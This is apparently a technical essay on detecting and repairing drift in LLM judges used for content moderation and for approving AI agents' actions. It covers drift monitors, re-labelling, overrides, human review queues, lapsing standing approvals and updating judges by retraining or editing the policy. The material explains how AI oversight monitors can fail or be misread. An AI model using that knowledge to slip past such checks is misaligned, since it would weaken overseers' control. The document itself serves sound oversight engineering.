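A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree, and a lower figure means that the judge is harsher. Let q be the average gap across all the anchors when monitoring began. The software then places two bets, whose payoffs per dollar are:

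- 1 + λ(q − g), which makes money if the judge has become harsher
- 1 − λ(q − g), which makes money if it has become more lenient

λ is the size of the bet, which the software chooses using only earlier results. If q is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge gives 0.6 to an anchor that people gave 0.7, then g is 0.45 and the first bet gains 5%. The software multiplies the payoffs to get the accumulated wealth. With R scoring criteria there are 2R such bets, and the alarm goes off when the wealth from any of them reaches 2R/α. Li mostly used five criteria and an α of 0.1, so the alarm was at $100.

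A harsher judge gives lower scores to new answers as well as to anchors, so it can set off the main monitor first. The software therefore waits for a guard window of W further answers before it blames the chatbot:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No alarm from either monitor | None |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the main alarm, or up to W answers after it | Judge |
| Main alarm, and no anchor alarm up to W answers later | System (the chatbot) |

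Suppose the main alarm comes at answer 700 and the anchor alarm at answer 900. With W = 300 the verdict is "judge", but with W = 50 it would be "system", and the company might withdraw a chatbot that was working well. A longer window delays the correct verdict when the chatbot really is worse, but it doesn't raise the probability of a false alarm about the judge above α. If the judge and the chatbot both changed, the verdict is still "judge", because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the chatbot. The company then has to fix the judge and check the chatbot again.

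### How well the test worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers with human ratings. Each stream had 1,200 answers, and each change came after the first 300. In one test, a different version of Gemini silently replaced the judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient on four of the five criteria, by at most 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers, or about 100 re-scorings. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

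The monitor never attributed this change to the chatbot, but that is weak evidence that it can tell a changed judge from a changed chatbot, because the main monitor looks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A better test used a stricter prompt, which told the same judge to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two. In half of the 120 runs, the chatbot's answers also got worse. With W = 300, the verdict was correctly "judge" in 110 runs and wrongly "system" in ten. With W = 50, 29 verdicts were wrong. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, every verdict was correct at W = 300.

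On the same data, Li ran a z-test after every re-scoring to compare a recent average with the original one. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. The Page-Hinkley test, tuned in advance on unchanged streams, had a false alarm rate of 8% but detected the more lenient judge only 8% of the time.

The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer, or 68–71% with the longer guard window. A version that cost 21% missed most of the real declines in quality. Re-scoring anchors accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 64%, because there is one re-scoring for every five answers. Re-scoring could be a much smaller share of a busy judge's cost, since detection depends mainly on the number of re-scorings. For a permission judge with 100,000 requests a day, 200 re-scorings would add 0.2%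 to the day's decisions and could reveal a change like the Gemini one within a day. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to label the anchors.

The tests replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary from run to run, so a baseline from a single run would be slightly wrong. An e-process that runs long enough could flag that error as a change, so engineers should average several runs when they set the baseline.

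### Repairing a changed judge

Once engineers know that the judge has changed, the right repair depends on how its scores changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of language models as judges of research proposals. If all the scores shift together, engineers can recalibrate the new judge. If the ranking of the cases changes, no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so engineers have to re-score the cases or keep the old judge. If the new judge stops distinguishing between cases, they shouldn't use it. One new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Someone who looked only at its average score would have concluded that it had become more lenient.

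Li's monitor could also miss a change like this because it tracks the average gap. If a permission judge starts blocking ten anchors it used to allow and allowing ten it used to block, the average stays the same. So engineers should compare each verdict with the stored one and count the changes in each direction.

Recalibration also has limits. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, going by the human scores. Calibrating it on 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. Going back to the old version is better if the provider still offers it, and the old version may be just as good a judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next.

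### When the overseers change

Li's monitor would not detect that the security reviewers had become warier, because the gap depends only on the judge's score and the frozen human label. If the reviewers change their standard and the judge stays the same, neither number changes and no alarm goes off. If the engineers then correctly update the judge, its scores move away from the frozen labels and the alarm goes off. Li tested neither situation, but both outcomes follow from the formula.

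Suppose the anchor set contains 200 requests, and the reviewers' stricter standard reverses the right answer on 20 of them. As before, the judge is right 95% of the time under whichever standard it has learned:

| | Agrees with the old labels | Agrees with the reviewers' current standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Reviewers stricter, judge unchanged | 190 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
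| Judge correctly updated | 172 of 200 | 190 of 200 |

The monitor has only the old labels, so the judge's results look normal while it is out of date. After the update, the judge disagrees with 14% of the old labels, and the bet described earlier would typically reach $20 after about 60 re-scorings. An engineer who trusted the resulting alarm would undo a correct update.

Li warns that labels can go out of date, which makes an alarm harder to interpret, and recommends re-labelling the anchors periodically. But as long as the judge stays the same, no alarm will prompt anyone to re-label them, so it has to be done on a schedule.

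### Re-labelling part of the anchor set

The engineers should keep the old labels when they collect new ones. Each anchor then has an old human label, a new human label, the judge's stored verdict and its current verdict. Comparing the two labels shows whether the overseers have changed, and comparing the two verdicts shows whether the judge has. Without the old labels, the engineers could still measure how often the judge is wrong today, but they couldn't tell why.

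Reviewers should label the anchors again without seeing the old labels or the judge's verdicts, ideally mixed in with their ordinary work. Some labels will change by chance because people often contradict their own earlier judgments, as the researchers who rated the same idea twice did. Suppose reviewers reverse 10% of their old labels even when their standard is the same. If they re-label 50 of the 200 anchors at random, the engineers should expect about five reversals. Under the stricter standard, about five of the 50 would be affected anchors, and the expected number of reversals would rise to nine. Nine or more reversals would happen about 6% of the time even if the standard hadn't changed, so nine would be weak evidence that it had.

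Choosing anchors by subject works much better. If 40 anchors are software installations, including all 20 that the change affects, re-labelling those 40 should produce about four reversals when nothing has changed and about 20 after the change. Nearly all the extra reversals would also go from "allow" to "block", whereas chance reversals should go both ways.

To recognise a change in the cases, the engineers also need fresh human decisions on incoming requests, which the regular audit provides. Together the comparisons give these patterns, leaving aside ordinary variation:

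| What changed | Judge's verdicts on the anchors | New human labels on the anchors | Agreement on incoming cases | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Differ from stored verdicts | Match old labels | Usually falls | Restore the old version or recalibrate |
| Overseers | Match | Differ | Falls | Check who authorised the change, then update the judge |
| Cases | Match | Match | Falls if the new cases are harder | Label more of the new cases |
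| Overseers, then a correct update of the judge | Differ | Differ on the same anchors | Falls, then recovers | Use the new labels as the baseline |
| Overseers and judge, independently | Differ | Differ, mostly on other anchors | Usually falls | Restore the judge, then update it |
| Judge and cases | Differ | Match | Usually falls | Restore the judge, then audit the new cases again |
| Overseers and cases | Match | Differ | Falls, even on subjects where the labels match | Update the judge and label more of the new cases |
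| All three | Differ | Differ | Usually falls | Restore the judge, update it, then audit again |

After a correct update, the engineers should start a new e-process with a new baseline. They can also keep watching the anchors whose old and new labels match. The judge's verdicts on these anchors shouldn't have changed. If many did, that would suggest that the update had side effects or that the provider changed the model at about the same time.

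The pattern for changed cases is the easiest to misread, because it also appears when the overseers change their minds about something the anchor set doesn't cover. If none of the 200 anchors involved unknown publishers, re-labelling them would not reveal the reviewers' new caution. Before concluding that the cases have changed, the engineers should find the kind of request on which reviewers now disagree with the judge and look for older examples that people decided at the time. If reviewers reverse those old decisions, the standard has changed, but if they confirm them, the new requests probably differ in some way that the judge handles badly. If there are no old examples, this kind of request is new to the judge, and the engineers should add some of the newly labelled ones to the anchor set.

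## Handling new cases and past decisions until the judge is updated

Updating the judge can take days or weeks, and a new rule often takes effect before the update is finished. In the running example, the outdated judge gets 1,900 of the 2,000 affected cases wrong each day until it is updated. In the meantime, the overseers need another way to handle these cases. They also have to decide what to do about verdicts that people and the judge have already given.

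### Delaying the rule

The simplest of the three choices in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Facebook's 2020 account, is to delay applying the new policy. When a policy becomes stricter, users may need the delay as much as the engineers do. Social Media Today (2025) reports that YouTube announced stricter limits on graphic violence in video games about a month before they took effect on 17 November 2025, which gave creators time to edit their videos. Engineers can use a delay like this to prepare the judge.

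A platform can also apply a new rule in some places before others. According to YouTube's log of policy changes, stricter enforcement against misleading titles and thumbnails began in India in January 2025, with other countries to follow. A staged rollout limits the number of cases that the judge gets wrong before it is updated.

Neither kind of delay is acceptable when the rule responds to an emergency, such as a diet pill that is poisoning people. Delay also usually makes little sense when overseers loosen a rule. Few people need time to prepare for a new permission, so waiting only prolongs a restriction the overseers have already dropped.

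### Applying the rule quickly and accepting mistakes

The fastest way to apply a new rule is usually an override, a hand-written instruction that takes precedence over the judge. If a security team bans a software package, an engineer can within minutes add an override that blocks every request naming it. This override makes few mistakes because the package's name identifies the affected cases almost exactly.

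Most rules are harder to write as a filter. Suppose a filter for the newly banned diet-pill adverts finds all 2,000 of them each day but also flags 6,000 adverts for permitted products. Blocking all 8,000 prevents 1,900 wrongful approvals and causes up to 6,000 wrongful blocks. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is more than about three times as harmful as a wrongful block. Approving an advert for a poisonous pill may well be that harmful, but approving a rude joke under a new rule against them probably isn't.

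When overseers loosen a rule, the override has to release blocked cases, but some of them may break another rule, like the post about Öcalan that also recruits for the PKK. The override should therefore cancel a block only when the changed clause was the sole reason for it. Engineers can do this if the judge lists the clauses a case broke, but not if it returns only a score.

Changing the judge's confidence threshold is even easier than writing an override, but less precise. When Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that its systems would miss more harmful content as a result. Lowering the threshold after the rules tighten may catch few of the newly forbidden cases.

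Lowering the threshold makes more sense when the rule stays the same and violations suddenly increase. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for violent content, hate speech, incitement and bullying in posts from Israel and Gaza, according to the Oversight Board. The Board warned that the change made Meta more likely to remove valuable posts that broke no rule. PBS reports that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

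If engineers update the judge after a rule change but leave a temporary threshold or override in place, it can keep reversing some of the updated judge's correct verdicts. Each temporary measure should therefore have an end date and a named person responsible for removing it.

### Sending the affected cases to people

Facebook's remaining choice is to rely heavily on human reviewers. This is most practical if the judge abstains on the affected cases, passing them to people without a verdict, and decides the rest as usual. A filter has to select these cases, because an outdated judge is likely to give its old answers with high confidence.

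If each reviewer decides 300 cases a day, 2,000 affected cases require 2,000 / 300 = 6.7, or seven reviewers. If only one in four of the cases the filter picks out is really affected, the reviewers have to read 8,000 cases to find those 2,000, which takes 27 people. With no filter at all, they would have to check every block after a loosening or every approval after a tightening:

| Cases that go to people | Cases per day | Reviewers needed |
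|---|---|---|
| Affected cases only | 2,000 | 7 |
| Filter matches, one in four affected | 8,000 | 27 |
| Every block, after a loosening | 10,000 | 34 |
| Every approval, after a tightening | 90,000 | 300 |

The 1,900 outdated errors make up 19% of the judge's blocks after a loosening, but only about 2% of its approvals after a tightening. A team can therefore manage a loosening with a poor filter or none.

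These figures count reviewers on duty. To keep 27 on duty every day of the week, a company needs 38 employees who each work five days. In the process the Facebook paper describes, the platform removes a reviewed post only if several reviewers agree. Two decisions on each of the 8,000 cases would take 54 reviewers a day. The paper also describes grouping nearly identical posts to save time. If the 8,000 matches contained only 5,000 distinct adverts, 17 reviewers could decide each advert once.

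Some cases also need specialist reviewers. Facebook sends factual claims to outside fact-checkers because judging them requires more expertise, so a new rule on medical misinformation could overload a small group of specialists while other reviewers had time to spare.

If the company has only 20 reviewers for the 8,000 daily cases, they finish 6,000 a day and the queue grows by 2,000. After six weeks it contains 84,000 cases, or 14 days' work for the whole team. A narrower filter would prevent this backlog but miss some of the affected cases. Suppose it returns 2,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are affected. Seven reviewers can handle all 2,000, but the judge still decides the other 1,000 affected cases and gets about 950 wrong.

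Unlike the quicker measures, human review gives the engineers the labels they need to update the judge, because reviewers decide up to 2,000 affected cases a day under the new rule.

### Holding actions that cannot be undone

A system needs a temporary way to handle cases that are waiting for a reviewer. On Facebook, a flagged post may stay up but appear lower in people's feeds, so fewer users see it before a reviewer decides. Another compromise between keeping a post and removing it is to put it behind a warning screen, as Meta did when it restored two videos from the Israel-Hamas war that it had first taken down.

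A permission judge can treat requests differently depending on how easily the team could undo the action. After the rules tighten, it might hold requests to delete data without a backup, pay a supplier or send customer records outside the company for review. It could let an agent edit a file under version control, since the team can restore the earlier version. If 400 of the 8,000 daily matches are irreversible, two reviewers can check all of them. The judge will still get some of the other 7,600 wrong, but the team can repair most of those mistakes if it keeps a log.

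After a rule is loosened, the outdated judge still blocks the actions it now allows, so holding them for review prevents no further harm. Reviewers should instead start with the refusals where delay is harmful, such as those that stop an agent from disconnecting a compromised server.

Platforms should also delay severe penalties, because a user who loses an account loses much more than one post. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, describes a YouTube test that gives certain channels facing termination for spam 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos. The test is unrelated to rule changes, but a platform whose judge is out of date could similarly postpone terminations until a person has checked them.

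### Which past decisions to reopen

Suppose a platform lifts its ban on adverts for home blood tests on 1 March, and its engineers update the judge on 12 April. An advertiser who complains in May may have a strong or a weak claim, depending on what the judge refused and when:

| Refused advert | Under the rule in force that day | Under the present rule | What the platform should do |
|---|---|---|---|
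| A thermometer, mistaken for a blood test in February | Wrong | Wrong | Correct the error |
| A blood test, in February | Right | Wrong | Decide whether to reopen such cases |
| A blood test, on 20 March | Wrong | Wrong | Correct the error |

The refusal on 20 March is an ordinary mistake because the old rule no longer applied, even though the judge gave the answer it had learned. At 1,900 such mistakes a day, the platform has 79,800 to correct after six weeks. With a dated change record, it can find most of them without waiting for appeals.

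The February refusal of an advert for a blood test is harder to settle. The platform applied its rule correctly, and an advertiser who ignored a rule in force has a weaker complaint than one who obeyed it. But if the platform also closed the advertiser's account, that penalty still harms the advertiser after the reason for it has gone. Past decisions are therefore most worth reopening when they still have effects, as a permanent ban does, while the refusal of an advert for a sale that ended in February can stand.

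Twitter used to let all decisions stand when it later changed the rule behind them. In October 2020 it changed its rule on hacked material after locking the New York Post's account. Its new practice, quoted in Axios' *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account* (2020), allowed an appeal under a changed rule only if the account had been "a driver of that change". This kept appeals few but favoured users whose cases attracted attention, because someone who had broken the same rule in the same way without publicity could not appeal.

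When overseers tighten a rule, the past decisions that may need revisiting are approvals. YouTube has handled these in at least two ways. Its 2020 rule against false claims of fraud in the US presidential election applied only to videos uploaded from 9 December that year. Under its 2025 rule on violent games, it may remove or age-restrict older videos, but it doesn't give their creators a strike, the formal penalty for a violation. The 2025 approach seems better when the content is harmful, because an old video can harm a viewer as much as a new one, but its creator did nothing wrong by uploading it.

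Checking every old post is rarely practical. At 2,000 affected cases a day, a year's total is 730,000, and 27 reviewers would need a year to go through the matches from the filter that is right one time in four. The Facebook paper describes reconsidering posts once they reach high engagement. A platform could apply this to old approvals by checking a post only when people start viewing it again.

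### YouTube's route back for banned creators

Reopening past decisions can become complicated, as YouTube's treatment of creators it had banned over COVID-19 and election claims shows. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that the platform dropped its rule against false claims about past US presidential elections in 2023 and its COVID-19 rules in 2024. Some restrictions remained, including a broader policy on medical misinformation. In September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that all creators banned for repeatedly breaking the retired rules would have a chance to return.

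Bloomberg Law's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) describes the pilot programme that opened on 9 October as particularly focused on people banned for things the rules now allow, but other banned creators could apply too, which made it broader than this promise. It was also narrower, because approval was not automatic. According to YouTube's announcement, creators had to wait a year after their termination, and staff would consider whether their violations had been especially severe or persistent and whether their conduct on or off the platform had harmed the YouTube community. The pilot excluded people banned for copyright infringement or for breaking the Creator Responsibility policies. According to YouTube's help page, some eligible creators would not see the option to apply at first.

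Successful applicants could start a new channel, but they didn't get back their old videos or subscribers. They could upload old videos again if these complied with current rules, and they had to qualify again before earning advertising revenue. One case suggests that the loss of subscribers can be large. Joseph Mercola, whose medical channel YouTube terminated in 2021, had more than 300,000 subscribers before the ban and about 27,800 on a later channel, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround*. However, he had returned before the pilot began, and other things may have reduced his audience.

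A successful appeal offers more than a new channel because it restores the old one. YouTube judges appeals by the policy in force at the time of the appeal, but accepts them for only one year after a termination. Suppose it banned two creators for the same COVID-19 claim, one in June 2022 and one in June 2024, and the claim became permissible in December 2024. The creator banned in 2024 would have six months to appeal under the new rule and recover the old channel. The creator banned in 2022 would have lost the right to appeal 18 months before the rule changed, and could only start a new channel.

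YouTube restored some older channels. The Washington Examiner reports that the streamer Sneako recovered his after a three-year ban over COVID-19 rules. Tim Gionet, another streamer, had to start again. He says YouTube told him that his 2020 ban was for hate speech, a reason he had never heard before, and that it had fully restored other channels banned for the same thing. His complaint is hard to judge without a record of the rule behind each ban.

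Retiring a rule doesn't by itself cancel the restrictions that follow from an old ban. YouTube, for example, doesn't let people with terminated channels open new ones without permission. *Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes taken off YouTube hours after rejoining* (Marcus, 2025) reports that the platform removed new channels belonging to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes within hours in September 2025. YouTube later said that the two men had gone outside the application process.

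People disagree about why YouTube reopened these cases. Alphabet's lawyers presented the decision as a commitment to free expression. Deseret News quotes their letter as saying that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove videos that broke none of its rules, although the company continued to develop its policies independently. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had testified and none had described coercion or undue pressure. He suggested that the company was trying to please President Trump, noting that within days of the letter it agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. Some conservatives doubted YouTube's motives for a different reason, which was that they thought it had restored too little.

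The letter and the testimony conflict less than Raskin implies. Officials can press a company without coercing it, and in several of the answers he quotes, the witness could not recall any coercion. None of this shows why Alphabet acted in 2025. The settlement's timing is suggestive, but YouTube had dropped the election rule two years earlier, under President Biden. Someone reviewing old bans needs the dates more than the motive, because a ban that rested only on a retired rule has no current basis, whatever YouTube's reason for retiring it.

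### Standing approvals for AI agents

A standing approval lets an AI agent repeat a type of action without asking again. For example, a developer might allow a coding agent to install packages from a public registry. If the company later restricts agents to a list of approved packages, the agent can still install others under the old approval. Updating the permission judge doesn't prevent this, because the agent no longer sends these requests to it.

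An approval should lapse when it covers an action that the new rule forbids. The approval to install any public package covers forbidden packages, so the company should cancel it or narrow it to packages on the list. An approval to run the project's tests can continue. To check approvals quickly, the company needs to store each one with its scope and the clause that justified it.

Cancelling every standing approval would be simpler, but the extra prompts could make people less careful, like the testers who faced many prompts in Anthropic's experiment. If only 60 of a company's 400 standing approvals depend on the changed clause, cancelling all 400 means repeating 340 questions whose answers haven't changed. An expiry date is a useful backstop for approvals whose justification nobody recorded.

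After a company loosens a rule, existing approvals can normally stay, but standing refusals need review. A refusal that only applied the old rule should lapse. If a developer refused for a separate reason, such as protecting an unfinished project, the refusal should remain, because a company rule that permits an action doesn't oblige the developer to allow it.

Cancelling an approval stops future requests but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. A password or access key the agent obtained under the old approval may still work, and a scheduled job may run again. The company should revoke the keys and stop the jobs that the new rule forbids. Whether to remove software the agent has already installed depends on why it is no longer allowed. If the company banned a package because it contains malicious code, someone should remove it at once, but a harmless package that is merely missing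 from the new list can stay until the next planned update.

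## Updating the judge by retraining, by supplying the rule or by editing stored cases

Temporary measures take up reviewers' time, and the judge keeps giving its old answers. To update the judge, engineers can correct its training labels and retrain it, edit the rule text it reads, or re-label the stored cases it uses. If they have divided the policy into separate questions, they may need to change only one question. The judge's design limits these options. For example, editing the rule text has no effect on a judge that doesn't read it.

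### Correcting the old labels and retraining

Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023) write in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* that the usual response to a policy change is to annotate the data again and develop a new model. A company rarely needs to annotate everything again, though, because an old label is still valid if both policy versions require the same verdict on that case.

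Suppose a platform bans adverts for a diet pill, and its judge's training set contains 100,000 labelled adverts. Under the old rule, reviewers accepted 2,000 adverts for the pill, and only those labels are now wrong. A search returns 8,000 possible matches, including all 2,000. One reviewer making 300 decisions a day can re-label the matches in 27 days, compared with 333 days for the whole set. The reviewers should know the new rule and shouldn't see the old labels. The engineers then keep a dated copy of the old labels, replace the wrong ones, add the decisions that reviewers made while the judge was out of date, and retrain.

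It is tempting to skip the search and just add the recent decisions. Suppose the engineers add 500 newly blocked pill adverts and leave the 2,000 old acceptances in place. Nothing in an advert indicates which rule its reviewer applied, so the model can't tell the two groups apart. Training pushes its estimate that a pill advert is a violation towards the share of such adverts with that label:

500 / (500 + 2,000) = 20%

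The retrained judge therefore still accepts the adverts. The engineers could make each new label count more than four times as much as an old one, but this would also multiply the effect of reviewers' mistakes. Correcting the old labels works better because all 2,500 labels then agree. But if the engineers find and correct 1,500 of the 2,000 old acceptances, the estimate rises only to 80%, and a platform that blocks adverts scoring above 90% would still allow the pill's adverts.

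Deleting all 8,000 matches would need no reviewers, but 6,000 of them have valid labels. These 6,000 are adverts for permitted products that resemble the banned pill, and without them the judge might learn to block every slimming product. *PolicyShiftGuard* provides some support for keeping such cases. It trained an image judge that reads the policy, and found that matched pairs of permitted and forbidden cases near the boundary were essential for that judge to adapt reliably.

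A new ban may cover something so rare that the platform has hardly any examples of it. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates training cases from a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples. It divides the subject into several dimensions so that the cases cover more than the obvious violations, and it has language models debate whether each label is correct. Small models trained on these cases consistently outperformed large commercial models and specialised guardrails on a range of custom policies.

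This could save a company most of the cost of labelling. But if every model in the debate misreads a clause of the rule, the judge will learn the misreading from their labels, so reviewers should check a sample. The method also won't work for an unwritten change, such as the security reviewers' growing wariness of unknown publishers, until someone describes it.

### Splitting the policy into questions

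Mullick and colleagues worked at LinkedIn, where they tried to avoid developing a fresh model after every change. They treated a policy as a set of themes joined by a decision rule, and trained a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about each theme. Their test policy on commercial spam had 17 themes, including cryptocurrency, gambling and medicines. A screening question asked whether the text promoted or tried to sell illegal or regulated goods. With q₀ as the answer to that question and q₁ to q₁₇ as the answers about the themes, a comment was spam if

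q₀ AND (q₁ OR q₂ OR … OR q₁₇)

To permit cryptocurrency adverts, the engineers delete that question. This needs no labels or training, and a comment that promotes both cryptocurrency and gambling still counts as spam. Engineers can add an exception in a similar way. For Meta's exception for discussing Öcalan's prison conditions, they could add a question that asks whether a post discusses those conditions. A "yes" would cancel a "yes" to the question about support for him, but the question about recruiting for the PKK would still apply.

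The screening question also reduces the number of questions the model has to answer. Suppose one comment in 100 is spam and the screening question lets three in 100 through. Only those three need the other 17 questions, so the model answers an average of about 1.5 questions per comment instead of 18.

A new prohibition is harder because the model has to answer a question for which it has no training examples. Mullick and colleagues simulated this by leaving some themes out of the training data and testing the model on them. They set the threshold so that 95% of the flagged comments were spam, then measured how much of the spam the model found. On average it found 33.7%, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary classifier. When the training data covered every theme, the figures were 48.2% and 41.4%. Splitting the policy helped most with new themes, but the model still missed about two-thirds of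 the new violations.

Results also varied between new themes. With one of the underlying language models, every comment flagged for fabricated items, such as fake educational certificates, was a violation, but the system found only 27% of such violations. For human body parts, only a third of the flags were right, and the system found 21% of the violations. Separate questions let the team see which themes the system handles poorly and collect labels for those alone.

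The screening question can prevent a new rule from being applied. Suppose the platform also bans unpaid advice to take the diet pill. Someone who recommends it to a friend isn't selling anything, so the answer to the screening question is "no" and the system never reaches the question about the pill. The engineers would have to broaden the screening question, which could change verdicts under all 17 themes.

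The models in the LinkedIn study are old, but newer work also supports the approach. *Asking For It* (2025) describes question-answering models that identify which of a community's rules a post breaks. They do worse on unfamiliar rules, but still better than earlier systems. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models perform much better when judging one rule at a time than when given a whole policy. Some of that gain arises because the one-rule test organises the relevant parts of the policy for the model. In practice, someone has to do that work, including noting which exceptions in other clauses apply.

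Asking many questions used to require running the model many times. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a model that answers many policy questions in a single pass, using roughly the same compute regardless of the number of questions, apart from processing their extra text. With a model like this, a team might not need a screening question and could avoid the problem with unpaid advice.

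### Editing the rule text

When the judge is given the policy as text, engineers update it by editing the relevant passage. They run the judge on some stored cases under both the old and new texts, check which verdicts changed, and then put the new text into use. The change can take effect the same day and requires no new training labels.

This works because engineers have already trained the judge on many different policies. To build one such model, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined and reworded these to make 40,000 policies, then generated conversations between users and chatbots that either followed or broke them. For a conversation x, a set of rules r and the correct verdict y, training increases

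log P(y | r, x)

An ordinary classifier learns P(y|x), which doesn't include the rule r, so engineers can't update it by replacing the rule. DynaGuard accepts custom rules, and its test policies used none of the rules it was trained on. Accepting custom rules isn't enough by itself, since Llama Guard 3, an earlier model that also lets users define their own categories, had an F1 score of only 13.1% on this test.

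The training labels still influence how such a judge applies an ambiguous term. GPT-4o labelled the DynaGuard conversations one rule at a time, and on 743 harder examples its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a company's reviewers apply "medical advice" more broadly than GPT-4o does, the company should define the term in its policy text.

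OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard tests models on several policies at once and counts a case as correct only if the model matches the human labels for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of cases, the smaller one on 43.6%, and the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%. These figures are low partly because of the scoring rule. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would be right about all five only 47% of the time. This is another reason to supply only the clauses that could apply to a case.

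OpenAI also tested the models on cases it had labelled in 2022. It supplied its current policies but adapted one to account for later changes, and both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9%. Others can similarly use old labels to check how well a judge applies a rule that has since changed, if they supply the version that was in force when reviewers made the decisions.

Newer models do better on some tests. According to *AdaGuard*, its 8-billion-parameter model was 89.5% accurate on the paper's own benchmark, ahead of a hosted model called Jev (82.4%) and GPT-5.2 (76.1%), but it trailed both on DynaGuard's benchmark. Even on AdaGuard's benchmark, GPT-5.2 found more of the violations (93.8%, against AdaGuard's 82.2%), so a company more worried about missed violations than about wrongful blocks might prefer it. No model is best for every policy. The guide announced in *Welcoming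 Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) sensibly begins with a model's accuracy on the user's own policy, then considers its cost.

A judge that reads the policy doesn't always follow an edit to it, as the tests with deleted rules showed, and its explanation may not reveal the failure. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include wording that isn't in the policy they received. To check whether an edit worked, an engineer should therefore compare verdicts on affected cases rather than rely on the model's account of which rule it applied.

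### When an edit breaks something else

Editing one passage can also change verdicts unrelated to it. According to Palla and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models can do much worse when the relevant information moves within their input, and that even switching from paragraphs to bullet points can affect their performance. Inserting a new clause near the top of a policy moves every clause below it, so adding it at the end may be safer.

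Palla and colleagues also explain why judges that read the policy are more exposed to this than trained classifiers. A classifier learns from thousands of labels, which outweigh a few misunderstandings by annotators. But a supplied policy may state a rule only once, so a poorly chosen word can affect every case under that rule.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) warn in *PromptOps* that a revision that fixes known failures can break cases the judge previously handled well. They cite *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), in which the same general instructions were added to prompts for different tasks. With one small model, Qwen 2.5, passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a task that required answering from supplied sources with citations. Passes rose from 4 to 22 on a task that required extracting information in a strict format.

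Someone who tested only the second task would have considered the new prompt a great success. Commey's experiment shows that a prompt can help one task and harm another. But the models weren't acting as judges, and the added instructions were general advice, not corrections of particular failures, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a corrected policy clause will have the same effect.

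Kleinkop and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the problem of maintaining a judge. They had language models rate 500 turns of customer conversations with online shops for bias, toxicity and unwanted personalisation, and revised the judge's prompt up to six times using human ratings. After turn 214 they abruptly changed the mix of conversations. In one method, a stronger model wrote six new scoring guides and six revisions of the current one, and the system kept whichever version did best on a small set of cases. The table gives the median results of this method for one judge and one kind of change, compared with a prompt that nobody revised:

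| Period | Average error compared with the unrevised prompt |
|---|---|
| Just before the conversations changed | 58% lower |
| Just after they changed | 12% higher |
| After the next revision | 11% lower |
| After the last revision | 25% lower |

The revised prompt did much better than the original on the earlier conversations, but then did worse on different ones. The researchers say this is consistent with a prompt that had become too specialised, but they didn't establish the cause. Across all the methods they tried, the prompts improved again after further revision, though most didn't regain their earlier advantage.

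This experiment changed the cases but kept the human standard the same, so it did not involve concept drift. It is still relevant to rule changes, because engineers who revise a policy text usually work from recent mistakes. If they reword the text until the judge gets those right, they may fit it to the latest disputes and make the judge worse on ordinary cases. When they compare two wordings, they should include cases that the judge already handled correctly, especially ones close to the new rule.

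No revision method was best for both judges tested. Rewriting the scoring guide took few resources but was fragile, while choosing different worked examples for the prompt gave steady results with one judge and little benefit with the other. In most settings tested, revising the prompt whenever recent errors exceeded a limit worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule, but it required an accurate human rating immediately after every turn, which few organisations could afford.

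### Editing a library of decided cases

Instead of reading a rule, a judge can look up similar cases and follow their verdicts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It decides a post in four steps:

1. A language model turns the post, including any images or video, into a structured summary. This contains six to eight quoted passages that might matter, the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the style of expression.
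2. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 stored cases with the most similar embeddings. Case i may vote only if its similarity to the post, s_i, is at least its own threshold, τ_i.
4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

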